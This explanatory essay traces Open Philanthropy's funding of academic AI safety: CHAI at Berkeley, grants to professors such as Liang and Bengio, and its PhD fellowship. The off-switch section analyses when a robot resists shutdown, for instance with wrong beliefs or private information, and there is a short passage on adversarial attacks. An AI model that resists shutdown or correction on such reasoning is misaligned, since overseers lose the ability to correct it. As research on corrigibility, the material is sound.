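In August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. It gave MIRI $500,000 the same year. CHAI's director, Stuart Russell, co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of the most widely used textbooks in the field. MIRI had struggled to get the attention of mainstream researchers, many of whom had learned the subject from Russell's book.

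### The founding grant

Russell's co-investigators were Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. They planned to study how machines could learn people's values from sources such as text and video, and how to handle goals that contain hard-to-define terms like "health" and "death". Other topics were how people's inconsistency and limited reasoning affect their values, and how to make tradeoffs between people.

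Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for wanting a center. A center would help researchers curious about AI safety learn about the subject and perhaps build a career in it. It would let those already working on AI safety spend more of their time on it. And a well-funded center at a major university would help establish the work as part of machine learning. The funder was also betting on Russell himself, because it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who focused as much on the risks of advanced AI.

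Russell already had research funding of about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, and about $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Most of this was committed or soon would be, and he did not plan to announce a center without substantial new money. He thought a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year.

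When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy forecast a 50% chance that two years later the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of the funder's relevant technical advisors would think the center had a reasonably good reputation in the field.

### A machine that is unsure of its goal

Most AI research gives a machine a fixed objective and assumes the objective is correct. Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, calls this the "standard model" and blames it for harm that has already happened. He argues that social media systems that maximize "engagement" have pushed people towards extremes.

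In his alternative, the machine's only objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer. It starts out uncertain what they prefer and treats their behavior as evidence.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then Russell's PhD student, formalized this idea with Russell, Abbeel and Dragan in a 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches someone act and infers the person's goal. The cooperative version is a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. The person can therefore choose actions that teach the robot, and the robot can account for being taught. The Berkeley researchers later called such games assistance games.

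### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch enabled. In the game, the robot is considering one action but doesn't know how much that action is worth to the human. It can act without waiting for the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or press the switch.

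Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and being off is worth 0. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses a similar version with two outcomes.

| The robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) | 2 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Wait for a human who always judges correctly | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
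| Wait for a human who errs with probability *e* | 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−10) × *e* | 6 − 10*e* |

If the human judges perfectly, waiting for their decision is worth 4 more than acting, because the human stops any action that would do harm. The robot keeps its off switch only because this serves the human better. The advantage of waiting shrinks as the human's error rate, *e*, rises. At *e* = 0.4, waiting and acting are both worth 2, and above that the robot does better to act without waiting.

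The threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the robot would be wrong if it acted alone. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot that leans towards acting should wait for the human only if the human errs less often than the robot would. A robot that was 95% sure of a good outcome would wait only for someone who erred less than 5% of the time, and a completely sure robot would not wait for anyone who might make a mistake.

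The human's choice also has to depend on whether the action is good. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, half the value of acting. Nate Soares and others at MIRI had earlier tried to adjust a machine's goals so that it would accept shutdown, but at best they had made it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot a positive incentive to leave the switch working by treating the human's decision as information about the action.

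Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. They also studied a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

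$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\dot{\pi}$ measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow the action as its value rises, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the quality of the human's judgment. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. In the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, the second term should outweigh the first, so the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

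In the paper's calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible.

### Objections, and Russell's answer

The result holds only if the robot's beliefs are roughly right. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a criticism by Ryan Carey, who showed that a robot with a wrong starting belief about human values or rationality can still resist correction. In the example above, a robot that puts the chance of a good outcome at 99% when it is really 60% will override anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. This is serious because an off switch matters most when the designers have made a mistake, which may be in the robot's beliefs.

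Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out another limit of their own model. In their game, the human is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If the robot could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and only then decide what to do. A related difficulty, known as the problem of fully updated deference, is that once a machine has learned all it can from people, any remaining uncertainty gives it no further reason to wait for them.

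*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber and colleagues, extended the game to cases where the robot knows something the human doesn't. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), they found that this private information can lead even a robot that shares the human's goals to resist shutdown. Suppose a robot has seen a test result that makes it 95% sure an action is good, while a human who can't see the result judges wrongly one time in ten. Acting is then worth 9, and waiting for the human's decision is worth 8.5. A machine far more capable than its supervisors would often be in this position.

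Other researchers have changed the mathematics of the off-switch problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) rewrites it as a standard game of incomplete information, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the human's stated preferences as signals from which the robot learns. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks the machine's goals in a strict order instead of relying on uncertainty about preferences.

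Russell conceded in 2020 that the game was only a partial solution, for much the same reason as Carey: a machine that wrongly believes it has perfect knowledge of human preferences can still resist shutdown. He maintained that the paper had "taken a bite out of" the problem and made it easier to discuss, because researchers could now point to the assumption they rejected. He also argued that his model is strictly more general than the standard one. Another paper from the center, *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), found that a machine performs best when it is neither perfectly obedient nor perfectly stubborn. Russell concluded from this that economic pressure for efficiency will tend to produce systems that sometimes ignore their users.

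Russell is right that a precise partial answer is better than a vague complete one, and most of the objections would have been hard to state without the assistance game. But the model describes how an ideal machine should treat its uncertainty, not how to give a large neural network well-founded uncertainty about what people want. Companies built language models without solving that problem. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, complained that nobody designs such models in the traditional sense and that they work on unknown principles. He cited an experiment in which CHAI researchers beat superhuman Go programs with a strategy no human player would fall for. The experiment supports his distrust of deep learning, but it doesn't show that assistance games are a workable replacement.

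### Standing, money and the forecast

CHAI set out to win over other AI researchers. It sent most of its papers to the most selective conferences in machine learning, AI and robotics, and Russell believed that this had helped make safety a respectable subject. In 2019 he published *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers. In 2020 he added the risks of the standard model, and the principles of his alternative to it, to the fourth edition of his textbook, which almost 1,500 universities used. Berkeley's AI admissions committee, which included several of the center's professors, noticed that more applicants were naming CHAI in their statements.

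Andrew Critch began work at MIRI on a proof about how two programs that can read each other's code could come to cooperate. Researchers there had conjectured the result but found it difficult to state rigorously enough for peer review. Critch finished the proof at CHAI, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019. It was the kind of theoretical work that MIRI favored, and the move to a university helped it reach an academic audience.

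By August 2018, the forecast's deadline, CHAI's researchers had published at several leading conferences, and attendance at the center's invitation-only annual workshop had grown from 30 to 50. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, an assessment for donors, later described some of the center's papers as among the AI safety papers best received by machine learning researchers. The part of the forecast about reputation almost certainly came true, since it required only one advisor's approval.

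The part about spending is less certain. The founding grant averaged $1.1 million a year, so to spend $2 million the center would have had to raise almost as much again or use up the grant early. By September 2020 it had nine faculty investigators, about 25 PhD students and five staff, but headcount is a poor guide to its budget because universities and other funders also support professors and students.

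Judging by Open Philanthropy's later grants, the center had probably reached $2 million a year by some point in 2021, but it may well have missed the deadline. In November 2019, Open Philanthropy added $200,000 over two years for research by students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019). It made a large renewal grant in January 2021 so that CHAI could expand its research and its training of students. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) gives the amount, as updated in April 2024, as $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year.

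The three grants add up to $17.7 million. Although CHAI was based at a university, it remained dependent on one donor. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists more than $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy and less than $1 million from two other funds through June 2022.

Publication counts are a weak measure of what CHAI's funding achieved. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) counts 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021. The publications it lists include work on inferring preferences and on why capable agents may seek power, but also general methods for making reinforcement learning more efficient, which advance capabilities at least as much as safety.

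### Where the students and faculty went

When the center opened, Russell said he hoped to "start training the researchers who will take this forward", according to Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*. The alumni section of CHAI's *Our People*, as it stood in September 2026, names 15 former PhD students and their later jobs:

| Type of employer | Former PhD students |
|---|---|
| Universities | Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT) |
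| Large AI developers | Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta) |
| AI safety nonprofits | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Lawrence Chan (METR, which tests AI models), Daniel Filan (MATS, which trains safety researchers) |
| Other companies | Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) |

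Some entries are years old, and the list is incomplete. It leaves out Andrea Bajcsy, for example, whom Russell's 2023 report names as a recent graduate and a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Even so, it is fairly clear that few graduates stayed in academia. Only three of the 15 hold university posts, and all three began their doctorates before CHAI existed. Two others took academic jobs and later left them. CHAI (2021) announced that Gilbert was going to Cornell Tech and Gates to Stanford. Former postdocs were more likely to stay. Karthika Mohan became a professor at Oregon State, and Erdem Bıyık at the University of Southern California.

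The professors had ties to the labs too. Abbeel was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, while helping to start the center. In 2024 Dragan went to Google DeepMind to lead its work on AI safety and alignment, although CHAI's page still lists her as an associate professor at Berkeley.

CHAI therefore did more to train people for labs and nonprofits than to keep them in academia. This met Russell's stated aim, since many of its graduates still worked on safety, and Gleave and Hendrycks went on to run their own safety organizations. The center did less to fulfill the funder's hope of establishing the subject within universities, where new professors would train students in turn. Hadfield-Menell's hiring may matter more to that goal than a single appointment usually would, because Russell believed he was the first person hired by a major university whose job talk focused on the risks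 of misaligned AI and on the center's model.

The moves are also weak evidence that safety research goes better alongside capabilities research, because students who finished after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 entered a booming job market. Some might have joined a company whatever they had studied.

### The center in 2025 and 2026

Russell still directs CHAI, which listed about half a dozen research fellows on its website in September 2026. They study subjects including how models handle unfamiliar inputs, how machines can communicate with people, and how to regulate advanced AI. Critch remains as a part-time research scientist and spends most of his time running a company, Encultured AI. If its term began on the award date, the 2021 renewal ran out in January 2026.

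Public policy has become a larger part of CHAI's work. In 2023 Russell signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and over the preceding year he had met officials and legislators in several countries and advised on the European Union's AI Act. CHAI's technical researchers still return to the question behind the off-switch game. In a project on CHAI's website in December 2025, Khanh Nguyen, Benjamin Plaut and two colleagues test how well a machine can learn when to act alone and when to hand control to an expert. They have published a benchmark with tasks from several domains so other researchers can compare methods.

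## Grants to machine learning professors

The Berkeley center was dedicated to safety research within a university. In 2017 Open Philanthropy also tried paying professors who already ran strong machine learning groups to spend part of their time on safety, while keeping their other projects, students and funders. Such a grant needs no new institution, but its effect is hard to measure because a professor with broad interests can describe a lot of existing work as safety research.

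### Percy Liang at Stanford

Percy Liang, a Stanford professor, studies machine learning and how computers process language. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave him $25,000 so that he could spend substantial time discussing a larger grant. Two months later it recommended a grant of $1,337,600, to run from July 2017 to July 2021. The money would support Liang and about three graduate students, and he planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the work.

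Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* gives three aims for this grant and others like it: to build a pipeline of younger researchers, to make progress on technical problems, and to further establish AI safety research as a field. A grant could do much to bring in younger researchers and establish the field even if most of the technical ideas failed.

Liang proposed to start with a subset of four topics: making systems robust to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to make a system fail; verifying that machine learning software is correctly implemented; building systems that estimate their own uncertainty accurately; and letting people specify a system's goals through dialogue in a natural language such as English. He thought experiments could show progress on all four. He also thought the general principles were reasonably likely to help with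 catastrophic risks from advanced AI, though that would be much harder to check.

Two technical advisors reviewed the proposal and recommended the grant, although they disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about the value of some parts. Open Philanthropy attributed these disagreements largely to differing intuitions and could easily imagine coming to agree with Liang. Daniel Dewey, who handled the grant, had doubted one line of research, but Liang had already persuaded him that it was likely to be useful. Open Philanthropy therefore left the agenda open and planned to talk with Liang in depth every six months and more casually about once a month.

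Renewal would depend on the advisors' opinion of the research, Liang's next steps, and how well the project had brought students into the field. Open Philanthropy thought the most likely reason to stop was that Liang might decide alignment research did not suit him or his students. It was "highly confident" that he shared its interests and values. One of its technical advisors, Jacob Steinhardt, was then a PhD student in Liang's group. Open Philanthropy did not name the two advisors who reviewed the proposal.

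### Mila in Montreal

In July 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a larger grant, of $2.4 million over four years, to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, now called Mila. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, led the institute. Bengio and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal received $1.6 million, and Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University received $800,000.

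Open Philanthropy let the professors set the size of their grants. It believed Mila was already fairly well funded, so it asked how much more they could use productively for safety research. Bengio said $400,000 a year, Pineau and Precup said $200,000 a year between them, and Open Philanthropy granted both amounts in full.

Open Philanthropy cared most about the researchers who passed through Bengio's group. Its advisors reported that many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent some time there before moving to other universities or to industry. If some of them became interested in safety at Mila, they would take that interest with them.

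Some advisors again had reservations about the research plan. Open Philanthropy said it would consider the grant worthwhile even if Bengio pursued exactly the projects he had proposed, but it left him free to change them and wanted his students to explore their own ideas. It would probably renew its support in 2020 if the research was going well and the two sides understood each other better, but probably not if Bengio was spending at least half the money on directions it did not find promising.

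That is a loose condition for a $2.4 million grant. It makes sense if nobody yet knows which safety research is best, as Open Philanthropy believed. It also meant the funder could be satisfied even if almost half of the work left it unconvinced.

### Certified robustness, an example

Liang's first topic produced some of the clearest results. An image classifier that scores very well on ordinary pictures can fail on nearly all of them after someone changes each pixel by an amount too small to notice. Researchers kept proposing defenses that others then broke. Liang's group wanted a certificate, meaning a proof that no attack of a given kind, including those not yet invented, can change the classifier's answer.

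The proof takes one line for a very simple classifier. Suppose a program tells a 7 from a 1 using the brightness of three pixels, each between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means 7. To make the program classify a 7 as a 1, an attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights.

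| | Weight | Original picture | Worst change of 0.1 per pixel | Worst change of 0.2 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Pixel B | −3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Pixel C | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Score | | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

The weights' absolute values sum to 6, so an attacker can lower the score by at most 6 times the permitted change. With changes of up to 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.6 and stays positive, so the answer is certified. With changes of up to 0.2, it can fall by 1.2, which is enough for the attack to work.

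A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel. The effect of a pixel on the score depends on all the others, so the slope of the score changes from picture to picture. If $s(x)$ is the score of the original picture and $\epsilon$ is the permitted change, every altered picture $\tilde{x}$ still satisfies

$$s(\tilde{x}) \ge s(x) - \epsilon \max_{z} \lVert \nabla s(z) \rVert_1$$

The last term adds up the sizes of the slopes for all pixels at each picture $z$ that the attacker could make, and takes the largest total. Computing that maximum exactly takes far too long. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with an easier problem whose answer can be too high but never too low, so the guarantee remains valid but may be pessimistic. They then trained the network both to classify correctly and to make the bound small.

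They tested the method on a standard set of handwritten digits. Their network misread 4.2% of the unaltered digits, and the certificate guaranteed that no attack changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. A strong known attack raised it to about 15%, so the worst-case error lay between those two figures.

Later that year the three researchers published a tighter bound in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018). On the same network it cut the guaranteed maximum error from 35% to 20%. It also guaranteed at most 18% error on a four-layer network for which an older method gave a useless bound of 100%. But each picture took about 25 minutes to check, and standard software could not handle the larger networks that work best on images. The guarantee covers only small changes to pixels. A real attacker might put a visible sticker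 on an object or reword a sentence, and nobody had a good mathematical description of all such changes.

The connection to advanced AI is real but weak. In its machine learning agenda, MIRI had called for methods that do not rely on a system failing to think of some strategy. A certificate is such a method within narrow limits, since it holds however clever the attacker is. But it requires an exact definition of what the attacker may do, and nobody can write one for a powerful AI system acting in the world.

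### Later grants

Open Philanthropy later funded many more professors, especially those at Berkeley or working on adversarial robustness. The table lists some of the larger grants and a small one to Stanford.

| Researchers | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley | $1,450,016 | Robots with badly specified goals |
| Aleksander Madry, MIT | $1,430,000 | Adversarial robustness |
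| Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar, Berkeley | $1,145,000 | Robustness and interpretability |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley | $1,111,000 | Robustness, learning people's values, combining preferences |
| Dimitris Tsipras, Stanford | $330,792 | Adversarial robustness |
| Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Adversarial robustness |
| Dawn Song, Berkeley | $330,000 | Adversarial robustness |
| Dan Boneh and his PhD student Florian Tramèr, Stanford | $100,000 | Machine learning security |

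The smallest of the security grants, for work by Boneh and Tramèr, shows the reasoning behind them most clearly. Security researchers look for the worst a model can do, while ordinary tests measure how well it does on average. Open Philanthropy considered this approach a promising way to check that models are "doing the right thing" in unfamiliar situations. It admired Tramèr's existing work and called the gift "a small nudge" to the field, but did not claim that he or Boneh would change direction.

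Steinhardt's grant paid for students in the group he was starting as a new professor, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* dates it to December 2019. By then he had been the funder's advisor, a student in a group it supported, and a grantee. In May 2025 his group received another $2,587,634 over three years to buy computing power, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*. That is more than twice his first grant, which suggests how expensive experiments on modern models had become for university groups.

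Open Philanthropy also renewed its support for Liang. In November 2021, a few months after his first grant ended, it recommended $1.5 million over three years, or $500,000 a year, up from about $334,000. It again hoped for technical progress and a pipeline of young researchers, but no longer mentioned establishing the field. It later added $250,000 for an engineer on Liang's project to test language models for capabilities, safety and fairness.

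### Did the grants relabel existing work?

The main objection to these grants is that professors may have done the same research they would have done anyway and called it safety. A well-funded group can move its existing projects onto the new grant and spend the freed money on something else. This is easier when the grant doesn't specify a research agenda.

The robustness papers give the objection some support. Liang and his student Robin Jia published a paper on fooling reading comprehension systems in 2017, the year the grant began, so the group was almost certainly working on adversarial inputs already. Shortly after the first version of the Stanford paper appeared, Kolter and Eric Wong at Carnegie Mellon released their own method for training a network along with a certificate. Their method worked on deeper networks and guaranteed at most 5.7% error on one of them. Even without Liang's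 group, the field would have had trainable certificates at about the same time.

Open Philanthropy paid for part of the work. The second Stanford paper acknowledges its support, along with an award from the Future of Life Institute. Steinhardt had separate fellowships. The grant may have sped up or expanded the research, but there is little sign that it led the group to study a new subject.

Levine and Dragan's project is a better case for the grants. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* dates it to October 2017. Like Liang, each professor promised about 20% of their time. In *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, they proposed to test whether real robots show early signs of the failures that safety researchers had predicted in theory. For example, a robot told to deliver a container of liquid might empty it first to make the trip easier. They also planned to interrupt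 robots during a task, by stopping them or guiding them by hand, and see whether the robots learned ways around the interruption.

Most robotics researchers would have little reason to ask that last question. Even so, the plan built on robots and learning methods from the professors' ongoing work. Dragan had already co-written the off-switch paper at the Berkeley center, so she would probably have studied safety without this grant. The grant may have affected Levine more, since his earlier research was mostly about making robots more capable.

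The students' careers are more encouraging. Aditi Raghunathan, the first author of both certificate papers, became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, where Open Philanthropy has funded her research on adversarial examples. Jia became a professor at the University of Southern California and received $320,000 in August 2021 for work on robustness, according to Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*. They and Steinhardt came from the same group, and all three went on to train students of their own, which few graduates of the Berkeley center did. The three are not a fair sample, because they are easy to find partly as a result of Open Philanthropy's continued funding. They might also have become professors without the grants. Still, the grants probably did more to increase the supply of researchers than to influence the choice of research topics.

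Open Philanthropy has kept its assessment of these grants mostly private. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky reported that staff had finished an internal review of the AI grants and might publish a summary. The renewal of Liang's grant implies that the advisors were satisfied, since their evaluation was one of the stated conditions, but the announcement gives no findings. A later Open Philanthropy guide to alignment topics for PhD students names about eight groups working on the problem, including Steinhardt's but not Liang's or Bengio's. The list gives only examples, but it suggests that Open Philanthropy did not see every group it had funded as an alignment group.

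The funder also became more specific about what it wanted. In April 2022 it recommended $16.6 million for alignment projects that work with deep learning systems. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* groups the recipients by research direction, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Relabeling is harder when a call for proposals sets research directions than when the agenda is open, though researchers can still apply with work they had already planned.

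Some people thought the funder had become too skeptical of universities. In a 2023 online discussion, one researcher complained that it had passed over academics who were obvious choices, and blamed a bias against academia. A staff member at the funder replied that she had been slow to contact them because of other work and had not rejected anyone. She added that she and the researcher did disagree about how much academic research had contributed to alignment so far.

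### Yoshua Bengio's later course

Bengio became the best-known advocate of AI safety among the professors funded in 2017. Like Russell, he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. He also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), as did Abbeel, Dragan and Song. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that is trying to build what he calls "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own in the world. Such a system could estimate how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm, and block it if the risk is too high.

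Bengio had started to take an interest in AI safety before the Mila grant arrived, which makes it hard to credit all this to the grant. When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, one online commenter remembered him as "pretty dismissive of the whole issue" three years earlier, and thought that a conference in early 2017 had changed his mind. The Future of Life Institute organized the conference, which took place at Asilomar in California. According to the institute's *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018), it produced a set of principles that explicitly mention superintelligence and existential risk, and many leading AI researchers signed them. At least one of Bengio's graduate students, David Krueger, was also already helping people enter the field.

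Bengio dates the decisive change in his views to much later. In essays and talks since 2023, he has said that he did not take the danger of losing control of AI seriously enough until after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its command of language convinced him that human-level AI could arrive far sooner than he had assumed, while nobody knew how to make such a system safe. He has also said he worried about the future his children and grandchild would have.

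In 2017 Open Philanthropy found "significant overlap" between Bengio's views on safety and its own. If both accounts are right, he could agree with the funder, accept its money and supervise safety research for years without feeling that the problem was urgent. ChatGPT explains the timing of his public warnings better than the grant does. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, went public with similar fears in the same months.

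The grant may still have helped in ways that are hard to trace. It gave Bengio's students a reason to work on safety and kept him in contact with people who had thought about it for longer, so he may have been better prepared when he changed his mind. His later collaborations had other origins too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a plan for AI systems with strong safety guarantees, and Bengio was a core author alongside Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The three of them and David Dalrymple, one of the two lead authors, credit their collaboration to the British government's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, where they discovered how similar their ideas were.

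## Fellowships for PhD students

A grant to a professor pays for students, but the professor has a large say in what they study. In 2018 Open Philanthropy started to fund some students directly. Over five years its Open Phil AI Fellowship supported 41 PhD students in AI and machine learning, at an estimated cost of $9 million, roughly half of what Open Philanthropy gave the Berkeley center.

### The terms and the theory

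Open Philanthropy gave its AI fellows $40,000 a year to live on, $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research costs, and full tuition and fees. The support lasted until the end of the fifth year of the doctorate and could be renewed. *AI Fellowship* lists unusually loose conditions that let fellows change topics within AI, take the money to another research group or university, or defer it during an internship. Open Philanthropy did not restrict where they interned and claimed no rights over their research. It would also try to keep supporting the work of fellows who wanted to do research outside academia.

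These freedoms matter because many doctoral students in machine learning are paid from their adviser's grants. If the grant is for computer vision, a student who would rather study how an AI system learns what people want may have to do that in their spare time. A fellow could choose the problem first and then look for an adviser interested in it.

Open Philanthropy preferred funding excellent students to funding specific safety projects, and it let them work out, alone and together, which research was most valuable. It published a list of promising topics but expected the fellows to find good ones that it had missed. Applicants wrote a two-page statement about their research interests, and Open Philanthropy thought it could learn more from their motives and reasoning than from their immediate plans. It also wanted the fellows to form a community, and its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*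 promised one or two gatherings a year where they could discuss their work and meet other researchers.

Its advisors and other researchers suggested the sample topics, most of which fell under reward learning, reliability or interpretability. Reward learning means getting a system to learn a goal that nobody can write down exactly. One simple solution is a system that always does what a person would have done in its place. Such a system would never do anything its operators disapproved of, but it couldn't outperform them. The research problem is to keep that safety in a system far more capable than its operators, who may then be unable to judge its actions.

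### The five classes

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Acceptance rate | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | More than 180 | 7 | About 3.9% | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | More than 175 | 8 | About 4.6% | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | More than 380 | 10 | About 2.6% | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 5 | 1.3% | $1,300,000 |
| 2022 | Not published | 11 | Unknown | $1,840,000 |

The costs are estimates because tuition and exchange rates change, and the funder revised some of the estimates. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* gives $1,135,000 for the first class, but the table uses Open Philanthropy's figure. For 2021, the table uses Good Ventures' count and cost. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* mentions four fellows and $1,000,000 but profiles five people, so its total probably leaves one out.

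The number of applicants more than doubled between 2019 and 2020. The increase is weak evidence of growing interest in safety, because the fellowship paid well and accepted students working on any topic in AI. The 2022 class was cheap for its size, probably because the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five fellows who had also won its award.

### Where the fellows went

The first four classes had 30 fellows. The table below groups 23 of them by one job each took after winning the fellowship. It also groups them by whether a substantial part of their published work concerns any of the funder's three categories (reward learning, reliability and interpretability).

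| Later employer | Substantial safety research, broadly defined | Mostly other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | Aditi Raghunathan (Carnegie Mellon), Ruth Fong (Princeton), Andrew Ilyas (Stanford), Peter Henderson (Princeton), Leqi Liu (Texas) | Chris Maddison (Toronto), Lydia T. Liu (Princeton), Max Simchowitz (Carnegie Mellon) |
| AI developers | Ethan Perez, Alex Tamkin, Jesse Mu and Stanislav Fort (Anthropic), Collin Burns (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta) | Noam Brown (OpenAI), Aidan Gomez (Cohere), Clare Lyle (Google DeepMind) |
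| Other companies and nonprofits | Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Dami Choi (Transluce), Julius Adebayo (Guide Labs), Felix Berkenkamp (Bosch) | Cody Coleman (Coactive AI), Jared Quincy Davis (Foundry) |

At least eight of the 30 fellows (27%) took university posts, nine (30%) joined AI developers and six (20%) went elsewhere. The later jobs of the other seven are less well documented, and counting them could easily show that more fellows went to universities than to AI developers. At least half the fellows (15) have done substantial safety research.

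That last figure depends heavily on the definition. Many people study robustness or interpretability without thinking about advanced AI, and a stricter count would exclude several of those included here. These might include Fong, who studies how image classifiers reach their decisions, and Berkenkamp, who works on robots that learn without crashing. The sorting also involved judgment calls, and some people have since changed jobs, including Fort, who has left Anthropic.

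The fellowship also can't be credited with all of these careers. Several fellows already had close ties to the labs when they won it. Maddison was a research scientist at DeepMind, and Gomez was a student researcher at Google Brain. Others worked under professors whom Open Philanthropy already funded. Percy Liang advised Raghunathan, and Jacob Steinhardt advised or co-advised Hendrycks, Frances Ding and Meena Jagadeesan.

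### Three careers from the first class

Raghunathan won the fellowship in May 2018, in the second year of her doctorate at Stanford. She had already worked on the first of her two papers on certified robustness, and the second followed later that year. She then became a professor with students of her own, as the funder presumably hoped, though she was already heading toward that career before the award.

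Brown was already well known for building Libratus, the first AI to defeat top players at no-limit poker, with his adviser at Carnegie Mellon, Tuomas Sandholm. He went on to Facebook's AI research group and in 2023 to OpenAI, where he helped develop o1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. Libratus played much better because it spent time calculating during a hand, and o1 likewise gets better answers by using more computing power on each question. Models like o1 were a large advance in capabilities, but they also write out intermediate steps that safety researchers can check for signs of misbehavior, so their effect on safety is mixed. Brown is clearly best known for making AI more capable.

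Maddison had been a founding member of the AlphaGo project, and his doctoral research at Oxford was on general statistical tools for machine learning. He became a professor at Toronto. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class*, by 2020 he was co-supervising Choi, who won the fellowship that year. Choi had spent a year at Google studying how to speed up the training of neural networks. She later joined Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems. A count of Maddison's own safety papers would miss his influence through students like Choi, although nobody can say how much the fellowship contributed to it.

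### Did it train capabilities researchers?

A program that selects for general excellence will also fund people who make AI more capable. Open Philanthropy could see this from the start, because some fellows' profiles stated such aims. Gomez was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*. In 2019 he also co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Coleman wanted to make the most advanced models cheaper to build, and Davis hoped that progress in AI would speed up technology in general.

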